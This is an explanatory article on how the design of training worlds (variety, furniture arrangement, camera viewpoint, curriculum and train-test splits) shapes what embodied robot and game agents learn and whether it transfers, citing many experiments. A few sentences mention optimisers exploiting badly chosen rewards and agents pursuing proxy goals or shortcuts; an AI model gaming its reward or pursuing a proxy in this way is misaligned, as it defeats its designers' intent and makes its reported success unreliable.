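# How the structure of training worlds affects what embodied agents learn and whether it transfers

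## Training worlds, agents and the kinds of generalisation

An embodied agent is a learning system that perceives and acts through a body, so its actions change what it perceives next. The body can be a physical robot or a simulated one in a virtual house or video game. The agent practises in a training world, which consists of a simulator or physical setting, its rules, and its method of producing new rooms, mazes or tasks. Designers usually want the agent to work somewhere else afterwards, such as in homes it has never entered. Generalisation is how well the agent's behaviour carries over, and it depends on the training world as well as on the agent's neural network and learning algorithm.

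A small experiment with furniture shows how the training world can affect transfer. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) trained a navigation system to find a named kind of object in an unfamiliar house. They trained it separately on two sets of 80 generated houses, using the same network, training recipe and budget. The furniture in one set was arranged roughly as people would arrange it, while the other set had the same pieces in the same rooms but at random positions and angles. In 36 scanned real homes, the system found its object in 35.57% of attempts after training in the orderly houses and 32.67% after training in the scrambled ones, averaged over three training runs.

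The three-point gap is large relative to what training adds to this system. The untrained system already scored 29.70%, and learning only affects where it searches; it builds its map of the house without that training. Practice in the orderly houses added about 5.9 points, and practice in the scrambled houses added about 3.0. With 40 or 120 houses, training on the orderly set still gave scores a little over two points higher.

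### How an agent learns

An agent acts in episodes. Each episode is a single attempt at a task and consists of a series of steps. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning left or closing its gripper. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it.

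In reinforcement learning the designer also supplies a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually counting later ones for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a cup and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. A delivery at step 20 is then worth about 0.82, and one at step 100 about 0.37, so the discount favours speed. Most episodes involve chance, so the learning algorithm uses trial and error to increase the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

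Imitation learning starts from examples of good behaviour. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that it fits demonstrated actions, while reinforcement learning optimises outcomes through rewards. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, assumes that the demonstrator acted well. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats it as ordinary supervised learning. A person steers the robot to the cup many times, and the network learns from the recorded pairs of situation and action to predict the action from the situation.

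Roboticists have practical reasons to train robots with demonstrations rather than rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that rewards are hard to design, that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen one, and that exploration with a real robot can be costly or dangerous. But what a robot learns from demonstrations still depends on the training world. If the cup stood to the left of the sink in every recording, the data would fit "go to the cup" and "go to the left of the sink" equally well.

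### A world as a family of decision problems

Mathematicians call a single maze or furnished room, with its rules and rewards, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function. The process is partially observable when the agent sees only part of the state. Both versions describe only one place, so neither covers generalisation to new places.

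Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training world as a family of decision problems, with a parameter called the context that picks out one member. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, write this parameter as θ and call each member a level. θ can be a random seed from which a program builds a maze, or an explicit list of settings. It stays fixed within an episode and can change between episodes. The starting state, the physics, the camera image and the reward may all depend on θ, but the set of available actions is the same in every level.

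Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ. Training draws levels from one probability distribution, p_train, and deployment draws them from another, p_deploy. Two averages follow, and a difference between them:

J_train(π) = average of V(π, θ) over θ drawn from p_train

J_deploy(π) = average of V(π, θ) over θ drawn from p_deploy

generalisation gap = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Training raises J_train, but the designer cares about J_deploy. In practice, researchers estimate J_deploy by averaging over held-out levels that stand in for deployment. If the agent gets no further training on those levels, its performance there is zero-shot transfer.

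For example, suppose a robot fetches a cup in kitchens. Its θ might include the floor plan, the kind of cup, where the cup stands, the height of the camera, the lighting, the friction between gripper and cup, and the instruction. A program generates 200 simulated kitchens for training, and each episode takes place in one of them. The robot is then deployed in customers' homes, and nobody can write down the distribution of those kitchens. The reward is 1 for a delivery, here without a discount, so V(π, θ) is the robot's chance of success. If it succeeds in 90% of episodes in the training kitchens and 60% in customers' homes (invented figures), the gap is 30 percentage points.

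The gap can mislead on its own. A robot that never moves has a gap of zero because it succeeds in 0% of episodes everywhere. A robot can also show a small gap because the customers' kitchens happen to be easier than the simulated ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement performance on the test levels.

The robot also does not see all of θ. It discovers the floor plan as it drives around, and it cannot determine the friction of a wet glass from a camera image. Two kitchens can therefore look the same but require different grips. A policy with memory can partly compensate by gripping harder when the glass slips. Kirk and colleagues count such adjustment within an episode as zero-shot because the network's training has ended.

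Whether the instruction belongs in θ is partly a matter of taste. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues separate the task, which is what the agent must do, from the level, which is where it must do it. One of their examples is cooking agents that follow recipes in different kitchens. The separation is useful because some pairs of task and level have no solution. A robot cannot fetch a blue cup from a kitchen that contains none. In their grid-world experiments, drawing tasks and levels independently produced mostly impossible pairs, and an agent trained on those pairs learned to solve almost nothing. Agents did far better when an algorithm favoured pairs with high estimated regret, which is the return of the best possible policy minus that of the current one. A broad p_train can therefore be poor for training if most of its breadth consists of levels from which the agent can learn nothing.

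### Same distribution, new combinations, new ingredients

"Generalisation" covers several relations between p_train and p_deploy, and success at one says little about the others.

The easiest test of generalisation uses a new level from the same distribution as the training levels. For example, a robot that learned to find a cup in 200 generated kitchens is tested in a 201st made by the same program. Failure usually means that the robot memorised its training kitchens. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, agents commonly train on 200 fixed levels of a game and are then tested on levels drawn from the generator's full range.

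Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the training kitchens had mugs on counters and glasses on shelves, and a customer leaves a glass on the counter. The robot has seen glasses and counters, but never a glass on a counter. Kirk and colleagues give a similar example with physical quantities. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses only familiar values, but the agent has never experienced them together.

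Other levels go further and include ingredients that were absent from training. In the friction example, this means a friction of 0.2, which is lower than any the agent has experienced. In the kitchen, it might be a cup with an unfamiliar shape, a counter more slippery than any in the simulator, or an instruction to rinse the cup instead of fetching it. Objects, physics and tasks can all change in this way, and moving from simulation to a real home tends to change several of them at once.

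Kirk and colleagues rank these demands by difficulty. The easiest is handling numerical values between those seen in training, followed by unseen combinations, then values outside the range seen, and finally new members of an unordered category, such as a new type of object. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle wholly unseen values correctly without some prior knowledge or adaptation.

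Many robot policies now start with such knowledge. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements, and its network has usually learned from large collections of images and text before it controls any robot. The network may therefore have learned about an object that appears in no robot recording, which makes it harder to tell old ingredients from new ones. Even so, when Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, tested three of these models on four simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and on 55 variations of them, the models struggled with most kinds of variation.

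Gao and colleagues sort variations by what they change for the policy: the image, the instruction, the movement required, or a mixture. A new sink colour changes only the image, while a heavier cup changes the movement and may not change the image. The models handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new movements, although they struggled when the camera was moved. Across models, scores on different visual tests were strongly correlated (0.84), whereas scores on tests from different categories were nearly uncorrelated (0.02). These correlations come from few models, so the exact values deserve little weight, but they are a reason to specify which kinds of variation a robot generalises to rather than saying only that it "generalises well".

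### The world's share and the network's share

An agent's generalisation may depend on its training world as well as on its network and learning algorithm. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) kept one ordinary architecture and found that changes to the world alone could make the agent generalise better or worse. Many researchers had argued that systematic generalisation needs an architecture with some symbolic structure built in.

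Comparisons between training worlds are hard to interpret. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, trained the same kind of navigation agent in either 122 virtual homes designed by people or 10,000 generated by a program. In scanned real homes, the agents trained in human-designed homes succeeded 19.15% of the time, and those trained in generated homes 12.53%. Each group did better in new homes of the kind it had trained in. In new homes from the same generator, the agents trained in generated homes succeeded 80.72% of the time and the others 9.57%. In new human-designed homes, the agents trained in generated homes succeeded 31.54% of the time and the others 54.81%. The choice of training homes made a large difference, but we can't tell from this experiment which feature of the homes was responsible, because the two collections differ in floor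 area, number of objects, visual quality and arrangement.

The furniture experiment comes closer to changing only one thing, but random placement often cut the floor into disconnected pieces as well. The largest connected walkable area covered 98.4% of the walkable floor in the orderly houses and 86.7% in the scrambled ones, so some of the difference may come from blocked paths rather than from how sensibly the furniture was arranged.

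Changes to the network matter too. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of their models, a different way of encoding the robot's movements raised success on visual tests from 38% to 62%. Replacing a language model of half a billion parameters with one of seven billion raised success on tests of altered instructions from 18% to 35%, though that difference could be due to chance. Training on a larger and more varied collection of robot data also raised average success, from 22% to 48%, on tests that altered both the image and the required movement.

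The effects of the training world and the network interact, so these figures do not give a percentage for each, and probably no such split exists. For example, training with many levels of grip friction can help a network with memory to recognise a slipping glass, while a network without memory may only learn one compromise grip. Anyone describing what a training world contributes therefore has to name the network, the change to the world and the test.

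### What a designer can change

Four properties of a training world recur in the experiments: variety, arrangement, viewpoint and order. Each corresponds to something in the formal picture.

Variety is how widely p_train spreads over the possible levels. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) reports results for robot policies trained in machine-generated scenes. On one held-out set of objects, success rose from 42.3% with one training scene to 62.7% with 25, then fell slightly with 100. The gap between familiar and held-out scenes shrank from 52.0 to 21.6 points, partly because performance in the familiar scenes fell.

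Arrangement is how the components of θ depend on one another. Chairs stand near tables and cups near sinks, so the position of one object gives information about the position of the other. A world can contain many objects without many of these relations. Liu and colleagues removed much of the positional information by scrambling the furniture, though they kept every chair and table in its room.

Viewpoint is the function that turns the state of the world into an observation. A ceiling camera shows the cup robot its whole kitchen, including its own moving body. A camera on the robot's head shows only a small part of the room, and the view changes whenever the robot turns. The kitchen and the task are the same, but the network receives very different data.

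When p_train changes during training, the designer chooses a sequence of distributions instead of one. The robot might begin with a cup in plain sight on an empty table and only later have to open cupboards. In reinforcement learning, the order can matter even if two robots practise in the same kitchens overall, because an agent gathers its own data. A robot that starts among closed cupboards may never reach a cup, leaving it no rewarded attempts to learn from.

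## Defining the test before building the world

A designer can more easily decide how much variety a training world needs, or how to place its furniture, after settling what the agent will face afterwards. The designer can therefore begin by listing everything that may differ between training and use. For the cup robot, the list could start with the components of θ and add the clutter around the cup. Existing benchmarks can help reveal omissions. *ELMO* (2026) tests robot policies on LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. None of the seven changes weight or friction, so a designer who cares about wet glasses would have to add friction to the list.

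The designer then decides, factor by factor, whether training should cover the whole expected range or leave part of it for the test. The agent can't learn from what is held out, so holding out values makes most sense for factors whose values in use nobody can list in advance. A simulator can cover most household lighting, but it can't include every customer's cups, so the designer keeps some cup shapes out of training to estimate how the robot will do with unfamiliar ones. If pursuing a proxy goal would earn the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in every training level, the test also needs levels where the two goals call for different behavior.

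The split should be final before training starts, and the designer should not use the test levels to choose between networks. Suppose ten saved versions of a network all have a true success rate of 60%, and the designer tries each on 100 test episodes and keeps the best. On average, the chosen network scores about 67% through luck alone. *REAP* (2026) trains a system to plan how a robot arm rearranges objects. Its block-stacking experiment avoids this inflated score by using 630 problems for training, another 99 for choosing among saved networks, and separate sets for the final tests.

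It also helps to write down what the test leaves unchanged. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, does this for each task. In one task, the robot moves a coloured block to a central plate and then returns it. The ordinary test uses three possible starting plates, while the out-of-distribution test uses four and also changes how the scene looks. To find out which change caused a drop in the score, researchers would have to test each one separately, which requires more episodes.

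### Four kinds of split

How a researcher can split levels into training and test sets depends on how much control the world gives. Kirk and colleagues distinguish worlds that generate each level from only a random seed from worlds where the researcher can set individual factors, such as friction or the number of objects. With seeds alone, the researcher can only choose how many levels to train on. Measuring generalisation along one factor would require labelling the levels or separating out the factors inside the generator.

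Creating held-out levels takes only new seeds for the level generator. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tests robot policies on three fixed sets of 1,000 episodes in generated houses kept out of training. This split detects memorisation if an agent has trained on a few levels, as in Procgen's protocol, but if the agent has trained on nearly everything the generator can produce, it mostly measures how well the learning algorithm worked. Kirk and colleagues think even this weaker version should be the minimum standard in reinforcement learning. Held-out levels can't expose a habit that suits every level from the generator, such as never looking behind the kettle because the generator never puts a cup there.

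Held-out combinations require control over at least two factors. With 4 colours and 4 shapes, there are 4 × 4 = 16 kinds of object. Holding out two colours paired with two shapes removes 2 × 2 = 4 kinds and leaves 12 for training:

| | Cube | Ball | Cone | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | test | test | train | train |
| Blue | test | test | train | train |
| Green | train | train | train | train |
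| Yellow | train | train | train | train |

The agent sees every colour and every shape in training, so unfamiliar parts can't explain a failure on the red cube, but unequal practice might. If the 12 training kinds are equally common, red makes up 2/12 of the objects and green 4/12. Changing the frequencies can't fully fix this. If red and blue made up half of all objects and each shape were equally common, every cone and ring would be red or blue. Green and yellow objects would then always be cubes or balls, so colour would predict shape even more strongly than before. It is better to compare the red cube with the red cone, which has the same rare colour but appeared in training.

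Holding out a diagonal (red cube, blue ball, green cone, yellow ring) keeps the colours equally frequent in training, and the shapes too. It is probably an easier test, since the agent sees each colour with three shapes instead of two. Kirk and colleagues similarly point out that if friction and gravity never vary together in training, the agent has no way to learn that they can.

The objects around the target matter as well. An agent told to fetch the red cube needs no language if the red cube is alone on the table. With a red cone and a green cube beside it, an agent that uses only the word "red" will still be right half the time, and one that ignores the instruction will be right a third of the time. *ELMO* also describes the Blocks benchmark, in which every scene contains the same five coloured cubes, so the robot can't identify the target by checking which objects are present.

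Held-out objects can be new examples of a familiar category, such as another mug, or members of a new category. MESA-Bench, by Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, has a separate test set for each, plus sets for new positions and new combinations of familiar subtasks. *Learning to Grasp Anything By Playing with Random Toys* (2025) goes further by training on objects with no practical use. Its robot policy learned from 1,500 demonstrations with 250 toys, all assembled from spheres, cuboids, cylinders and rings. It then grasped 64 real objects from a standard research set with 67% success. This is evidence of transfer to new shapes, though grasping is only one step in using an object.

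When a factor has a natural order, such as the number of blocks, testing one held-out value reveals little. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) lists earlier results, including those of a system that Janisch and colleagues (2020) trained on five blocks in a symbolic world without physics. Its success rate was 0.78 with 20 blocks and 0.54 with 30, so a test that stopped at 20 would have missed the further decline.

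With held-out generators or whole held-out worlds, the test levels come from a new source, which might be another program, human designers or scans of real buildings. Khanna and colleagues' comparison of virtual homes was partly a test of this kind. Agents trained in generated homes did far worse in test homes designed by people than in those made by the program.

### An early warning from four video games

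Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues ran such a test on four simple arcade games in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018). They wrote a level generator for each game after studying its five human-designed levels, and gave each generator a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. One group of agents trained at difficulty 1 throughout. For another group, the difficulty rose when the agent won and fell when it lost. Both groups then played new generated levels and the human-designed ones.

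The results depended heavily on the game. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained with adjustable difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems under fire, an agent trained at full difficulty reached 63% of the maximum score on hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. The Solarfox result comes from a single training run.

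The Frogs agents failed all five human-designed levels, though testing only on generated levels would have made them look competent. One of the five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues could not say exactly why the agents failed the other four.

A designer can look for such mismatches before training anything. Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard levels per game, compressed each to two numbers, and plotted them with the human-designed levels. In Boulderdash, a digging game, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones, which were more like caves. But a plot that shows no mismatch does not guarantee that agents will transfer. In Zelda, a dungeon game, the human-designed levels did not stand out, but the best agents scored 66% of the maximum on hard generated levels and 11% to 47% on the human-designed ones.

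### How scores mislead

The Frogs agents trained at full difficulty had a gap of zero that hid their failure, because they scored 0.00 on both the hard generated levels and the human-designed ones. Researchers can avoid misleading readers by reporting both scores beside the random-play score and the maximum possible score, as Justesen and colleagues do. The gap is still useful when two agents do about equally well on the test, or when the user cares most about avoiding an unexpected drop in performance after deployment.

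Chance is harder to handle because it enters twice. A random seed determines the network's starting weights and many of the accidents of training, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different agents. Each agent then has good and bad luck in its test episodes. For S training runs with n test episodes each, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(Sn)

where p is the success rate and σ is the true spread between runs. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. If σ is 10 percentage points and there are five runs, the average has a standard error of about 4.5 points however many episodes each agent plays.

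Published comparisons often use too few trials to establish the differences they report. *AffordTrajDP* (2026) reports results on its simulated tasks over five seeds of 30 trials each, and includes the spread so readers can judge the uncertainty. On a cube-stacking task, one earlier method scored 75.3% and another 84.0%, with standard deviations across seeds of 12.8 and 8.0 points. The 8.7-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

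The remedy is to repeat the training as well as the test, and to show every run. In one training run of *REAP*'s block-stacking experiment, the policy never learned the hardest level, with six to eight blocks. Averaging the runs would make that failure look like a moderate decline in all of them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* gives every policy the same episodes and noise seeds, which removes another source of luck from comparisons but doesn't replace additional training runs.

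Normalisation puts different tasks on a common scale, often with random play at 0 and the maximum at 1. Some correction of this kind is necessary because raw scores can make transfer look better than it is. In Boulderdash, agents trained at full difficulty scored 28% of the maximum on hard generated levels, but between 10% and 20% on human-designed ones. The raw scores, 8.3 points and 5.1 to 10.3 points, obscure this drop because the human-designed levels offered far more points.

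An average over several tasks can hide complete failure in one of them. On the common scale, the agents trained at full difficulty average 0.23 over the human-designed levels of all four games, but they score 0.66 in Solarfox, 0.15 in Zelda, 0.10 in Boulderdash and 0.00 in Frogs. Reporting the raw score for each task, and the worst task beside the average, makes such a failure visible.

### A small world for tracing failures

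Even from a sound score, researchers can't tell why a robot failed. It may have chosen the wrong block or dropped the right one. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built *ToyBlocks*, a simulated world released in November 2026, to separate such causes. It contains a robot arm, a table and blocks with letters or pictures on their faces. The robot pushes, flips and stacks the blocks, sometimes to spell a word, and may have to turn one to find the letter it needs.

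A planning program with access to every block's exact position generates the demonstrations, so researchers can change the training data without steering a robot by hand. PyTorchKR's *ToyBlocks* (2026), a guide to the documentation, explains that the simulator records the movements first and produces the camera images later. Researchers can therefore show the same movements under different lighting to isolate the effect of appearance. The data also separates familiar block types from held-out ones and easy starting orientations from difficult ones, so researchers can distinguish trouble with a new block from trouble with flipping.

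WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes the first experiments. Ai2 trained three existing robot models on the left side of the table and tested them on the right. It also trained them on stacks of two and five blocks and tested them on stacks of three and four. The models did poorly on both tests, although they had already learned from large datasets. Ai2 improved the results but considers the problem far from solved. The stacking result qualifies Kirk and colleagues' ranking, which puts values between those seen in training among the easiest. With only two heights in training, a model may learn two separate routines rather than a rule for adding another block.

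Researchers can also replace one component and keep the rest fixed. When they gave an action model called ManiFlow-TB a ready-made plan, it completed 54% to 59% of 128 simulated trials with three blocks, so bad planning can't explain the remaining failures. (Chance alone would produce a spread of about five points with 128 trials.) In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 directed the arm to find letters and spell words. It succeeded in 24% of cases with the standard descriptions of the arm's skills, 36% with descriptions by a human expert and 63% with descriptions it had written itself. The standard descriptions evidently caused many of the original failures.

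The published data contains only successful demonstrations, so difficult starting positions are underrepresented. If a policy fails from those positions, it may be because it had less practice with them. The data card lists 3,000 distinct training problems, but the project's homepage lists about 30,000, so anyone studying the effect of variety should count them in the files.

Ai2 favors a narrow world because, it argues, an open-ended one contains too many objects and interactions to combine realistic physics, automatic data, demanding tasks and broad coverage. Some evidence supports the simulation's realism. Policies trained only in the simulation performed single skills, such as picking up or flipping a block, in 81% of trials on a real arm and 80% in simulation. They spelled words successfully in 15 of 30 trials on the real arm and 55.5% in simulation, but with only 30 real trials, the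 true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

But a cause of failure that dominates on a table of blocks may matter little in a home. Nine months earlier, in *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026), the same institute, Ai2, had argued for many unique scenarios rather than tightly controlled settings. MolmoSpaces has more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects, according to The Decoder. Testing across such scenes is a better guide to success in unfamiliar homes, but when a robot fails, the cause may be hard to identify because the floor plan, object, lighting and clutter may all be new at once.

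The two approaches work best in sequence. If a robot trained with a cup on the left of a table fails when the cup is on the right, the designer can vary only the cup's position in the broad world and see whether the same failure appears. This requires a broad world with adjustable factors. Kirk and colleagues also recommend this design, in which a program fills in most of each level and the researcher controls the factors under study.

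## Changing only the world: the simulated-room experiments

If an agent can't handle new combinations of familiar parts, a designer can change its network or its training world. Hill and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, changed the training world by varying how many words their agent learned, what its camera showed and whether it could move. Their results bear on an old dispute about neural networks.

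### The dispute over systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought "systematicity" and used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They defended the classical view that thoughts consist of symbols the mind can rearrange, so someone who can form the first thought has everything needed for the second. A neural network need not contain such symbols, so it might learn one sentence without the other.

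Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained the networks of their day to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. When they held out a random fifth of the 20,910 possible commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the held-out commands correctly. They then trained the networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on other verbs in many combinations. Of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice", the best network translated 1.2% correctly.

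The training data contributed to this failure. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%, probably because it had seen the turning action in other commands, such as "walk left", which also begins with a left turn. Adding combined commands with "jump" to the training set also raised accuracy on the remaining ones, to 38.3% with 8 different examples and 88.4% with 32. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would not need any of these examples.

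*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) found a similar dependence with pictures. Networks saw five scattered letters and digits and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an A was to the left of a B. The researchers varied how many partners each symbol was paired with in the training questions but always used a million training examples. With one partner per symbol, a general-purpose network called FiLM got about 35% of questions about new pairs wrong, and another, called MAC, got 14% wrong. Both got under 1% wrong when training covered every pair. A third network had a separate module for each symbol and for the relation, connected to match the question's structure. It solved even the one-partner version.

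The networks may have failed because they lacked built-in structure of this kind or, as Hill and colleagues suggested, because they had only strings of words or single pictures to learn from and no world to act in.

### Lifting and putting

The agent learns by reinforcement learning in a simulated room with everyday objects, which it sees in first person. One network processes the camera image, a second reads the instruction word by word, and a third, which has a memory, combines their outputs and chooses an action at every step. The agent has no module for nouns or verbs. It has 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects, and a simple instruction such as "find a toothbrush" takes about 20 steps to carry out.

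For the lifting test, Hill and colleagues trained the agent to find 43 objects and to lift 31 of them. Finding an object meant coming within two metres and looking at it for five steps without lifting it. Lifting one meant holding it more than half a metre high for two seconds. They then asked the agent to lift the 12 objects it had only practised finding, which included a helicopter, a train and a vase. Each room contained two objects, so an agent that ignored the noun would choose correctly half the time, but this agent was almost always right. It did equally well when its lifting instructions in training had mentioned only colours ("lift a green object") and the test instructions named the objects.

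Putting took longer than lifting because the agent had to choose one of three small objects, carry it to a bed or a tray as instructed, and set it down without knocking it against something like the headboard. It practised this with about 20 objects and only lifted another 10. When Hill and colleagues asked it to put those 10 on the bed or tray, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Choosing the object and the destination at random would succeed about one time in six.

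These scores are far above the 1.2% on "jump", but the simulator made the physical part easy. Lifting takes nearly the same actions whatever the object's shape. A white box appears around any object within reach, and a vertical line below a held object shows where it will land. To lift a new object, the agent therefore needed little new movement and mainly had to connect a familiar routine with a familiar name. These tests don't measure physical differences between objects that matter to a real robot, which may learn to lift mugs and still drop a wet glass.

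### How many words the agent negates

The same agent failed badly at negation. Hill and colleagues placed two objects in the room and gave instructions such as "find a box" or "find a not box", where the second meant the other object. The agent practised the positive form with every object and the negative form with only some. They then tested the negative form on eight other objects:

| Words negated in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
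|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing would score 0.50, but after training on six words, the agent went to the object it should have avoided more often than to the correct one. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each negative instruction as a whole, with "not box" standing for the five other objects in the negation set. That interpretation works in training but gives no meaning to a new instruction such as "not teddy".

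The agent improved a lot when it was trained with more words, but not only because it had more practice with negation. It also learned the positive instruction for every added object, which gave it more general experience of objects and their names.

In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) challenged the idea that agents need about 100 examples to learn negation. They trained agents in grid worlds, including an agent with the kind of image-processing network that Hill and colleagues had used, and tested each agent with two kinds of instruction about new objects. "Reliable" instructions pointed to the object that earned a reward, and "deceptive" ones to the object that carried a penalty. An agent that understands "not" should earn much more with reliable instructions.

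After training on 20 negated objects until its performance levelled off, the agent scored 1.18 with reliable instructions and 1.61 with deceptive ones, where random walking scores 1, so it was doing roughly the opposite of what it was told. León and colleagues then repeated the training but kept the version of the network that did best on separate validation objects. It scored 3.09 with reliable instructions and 1.26 with deceptive ones. The agent had evidently learned a usable meaning of "not" and lost it with further training, as it began to treat each negated phrase as a single word.

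With only six negated objects, this network did no better with reliable instructions (3.52) than with deceptive ones (3.49). But a network whose image filters matched the size of the grid's squares earned 2.20 with reliable instructions and 0.44 with deceptive ones. So the number of words an agent needs depends on its network and on when training stops. This challenge is limited because using six extra objects to choose a network draws on information from those objects, even though the agent never trains on them, and because a camera image of a real room has no grid squares for the filters to match.

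### Where the camera is

Hill and colleagues next compared their 3D worlds with a flat grid that the agent saw from above, starting with a test of colours and shapes. In the 3D version, the agent trained on 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, and was tested on the other four: a hat and an ice lolly, each in red and green. Test accuracy was 0.97 in 3D and 0.91 in the grid. With five training runs in each world, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

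In the second comparison, the agent had to put objects on the bed, which was the only destination. It practised with three objects and was tested on seven others. Its accuracy in training was almost perfect in both worlds, but in the test it scored 63% in the 3D room and 40% in the grid. Both scores are far below the 90% of the earlier test, in which the agent had practised putting about 20 objects. The tasks differ in other ways, but the number of practised objects may have mattered more here than whether the world was 2D or 3D.

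To find out what the grid lacked, Hill and colleagues replaced its fixed view of the whole 9 × 9 room with a view that moved with the agent and showed only the 5 × 5 squares around it. Training accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.93, but test accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.60. The five runs varied a lot, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points.

The new view differed from the old one in more than its centre, and Hill and colleagues ran control experiments to separate the differences:

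- The agent could no longer see the whole room, so it may have had to learn to remember things, and this might have made it more robust. But when they enlarged the moving window until the whole room was always visible, the agent scored 0.64.
- In the fixed view, a carried object covered the agent, which then had to remember where it was. When they made the agent visible behind the object, it scored 0.38, compared with 0.42 when hidden.

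The first control also strengthens the main result. Its runs varied little, so the gap between 0.64 and the fixed view's 0.40 is harder to attribute to chance, although the larger window had a slightly lower resolution. Together, these results suggest that keeping the agent at the same place in its own image helps. They also weaken the case that realism itself helps, because a flat grid with a moving camera did about as well as the 3D room. The third dimension therefore added little detectable benefit on this task.

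Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested the idea in simple arcade games. They centred the image on the player, rotated it so the player always faced up, or cropped it to the player's surroundings. The table gives the agents' win rates on new levels, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
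|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whole map | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

Centring alone made a large difference only in Solarfox, where the player has to keep its distance from bullets and the edges of the map. In Simple Zelda, the key and the door were always to the player's left in training and to the right in the test. Agents with a fixed view learned to go left and never won a test level. Rotating the view helped because left on the map no longer corresponded to one direction in the image.

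Even then, the agents initially got around the change by using the pixels of the rotated player figure to work out which way was left on the map, so Ye and colleagues had to replace the figure with a plain square. The agents did poorly with every view in Boulderdash, which they had barely learned to play in training.

### Cameras on a robot's hand

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why generalisation appears in some conditions and not in others. For viewpoint, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, supply part of an explanation. Let O(s) be the camera's image of state s, and let T be a change to the state, such as raising the table, the cube on it and the robot's gripper by the same amount. To a camera on the gripper, the cube looks the same as before:

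O(T(s)) = O(s), and therefore π(O(T(s))) = π(O(s))

A policy that uses only this image will act exactly as it did at the old height, without having learned anything about table heights. In the image from a camera fixed in the room, everything has moved, and a policy that uses that image has to learn that the movement doesn't matter.

Hsu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, then changed the table's height, its texture or the other objects on it. Their policies also received the gripper's position, so the equation holds only approximately. With imitation learning, the arm succeeded in 92.2% of the changed situations using the hand camera and 64.4% using the fixed camera, though both did equally well in training. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 94.7% and 46.6%. The reinforcement-learning gap overstates the effect on generalisation, because the fixed-camera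 agent never learned the training task when there were other objects on the table.

Hsu and colleagues trained both versions on a real arm, using 360 demonstrations of grasping a sponge. Both succeeded 85% of the time under training conditions. After similar changes to the table and the objects on it, success fell to 52% with the hand camera and 20% with the fixed camera, so the hand camera helped but did not prevent a large drop.

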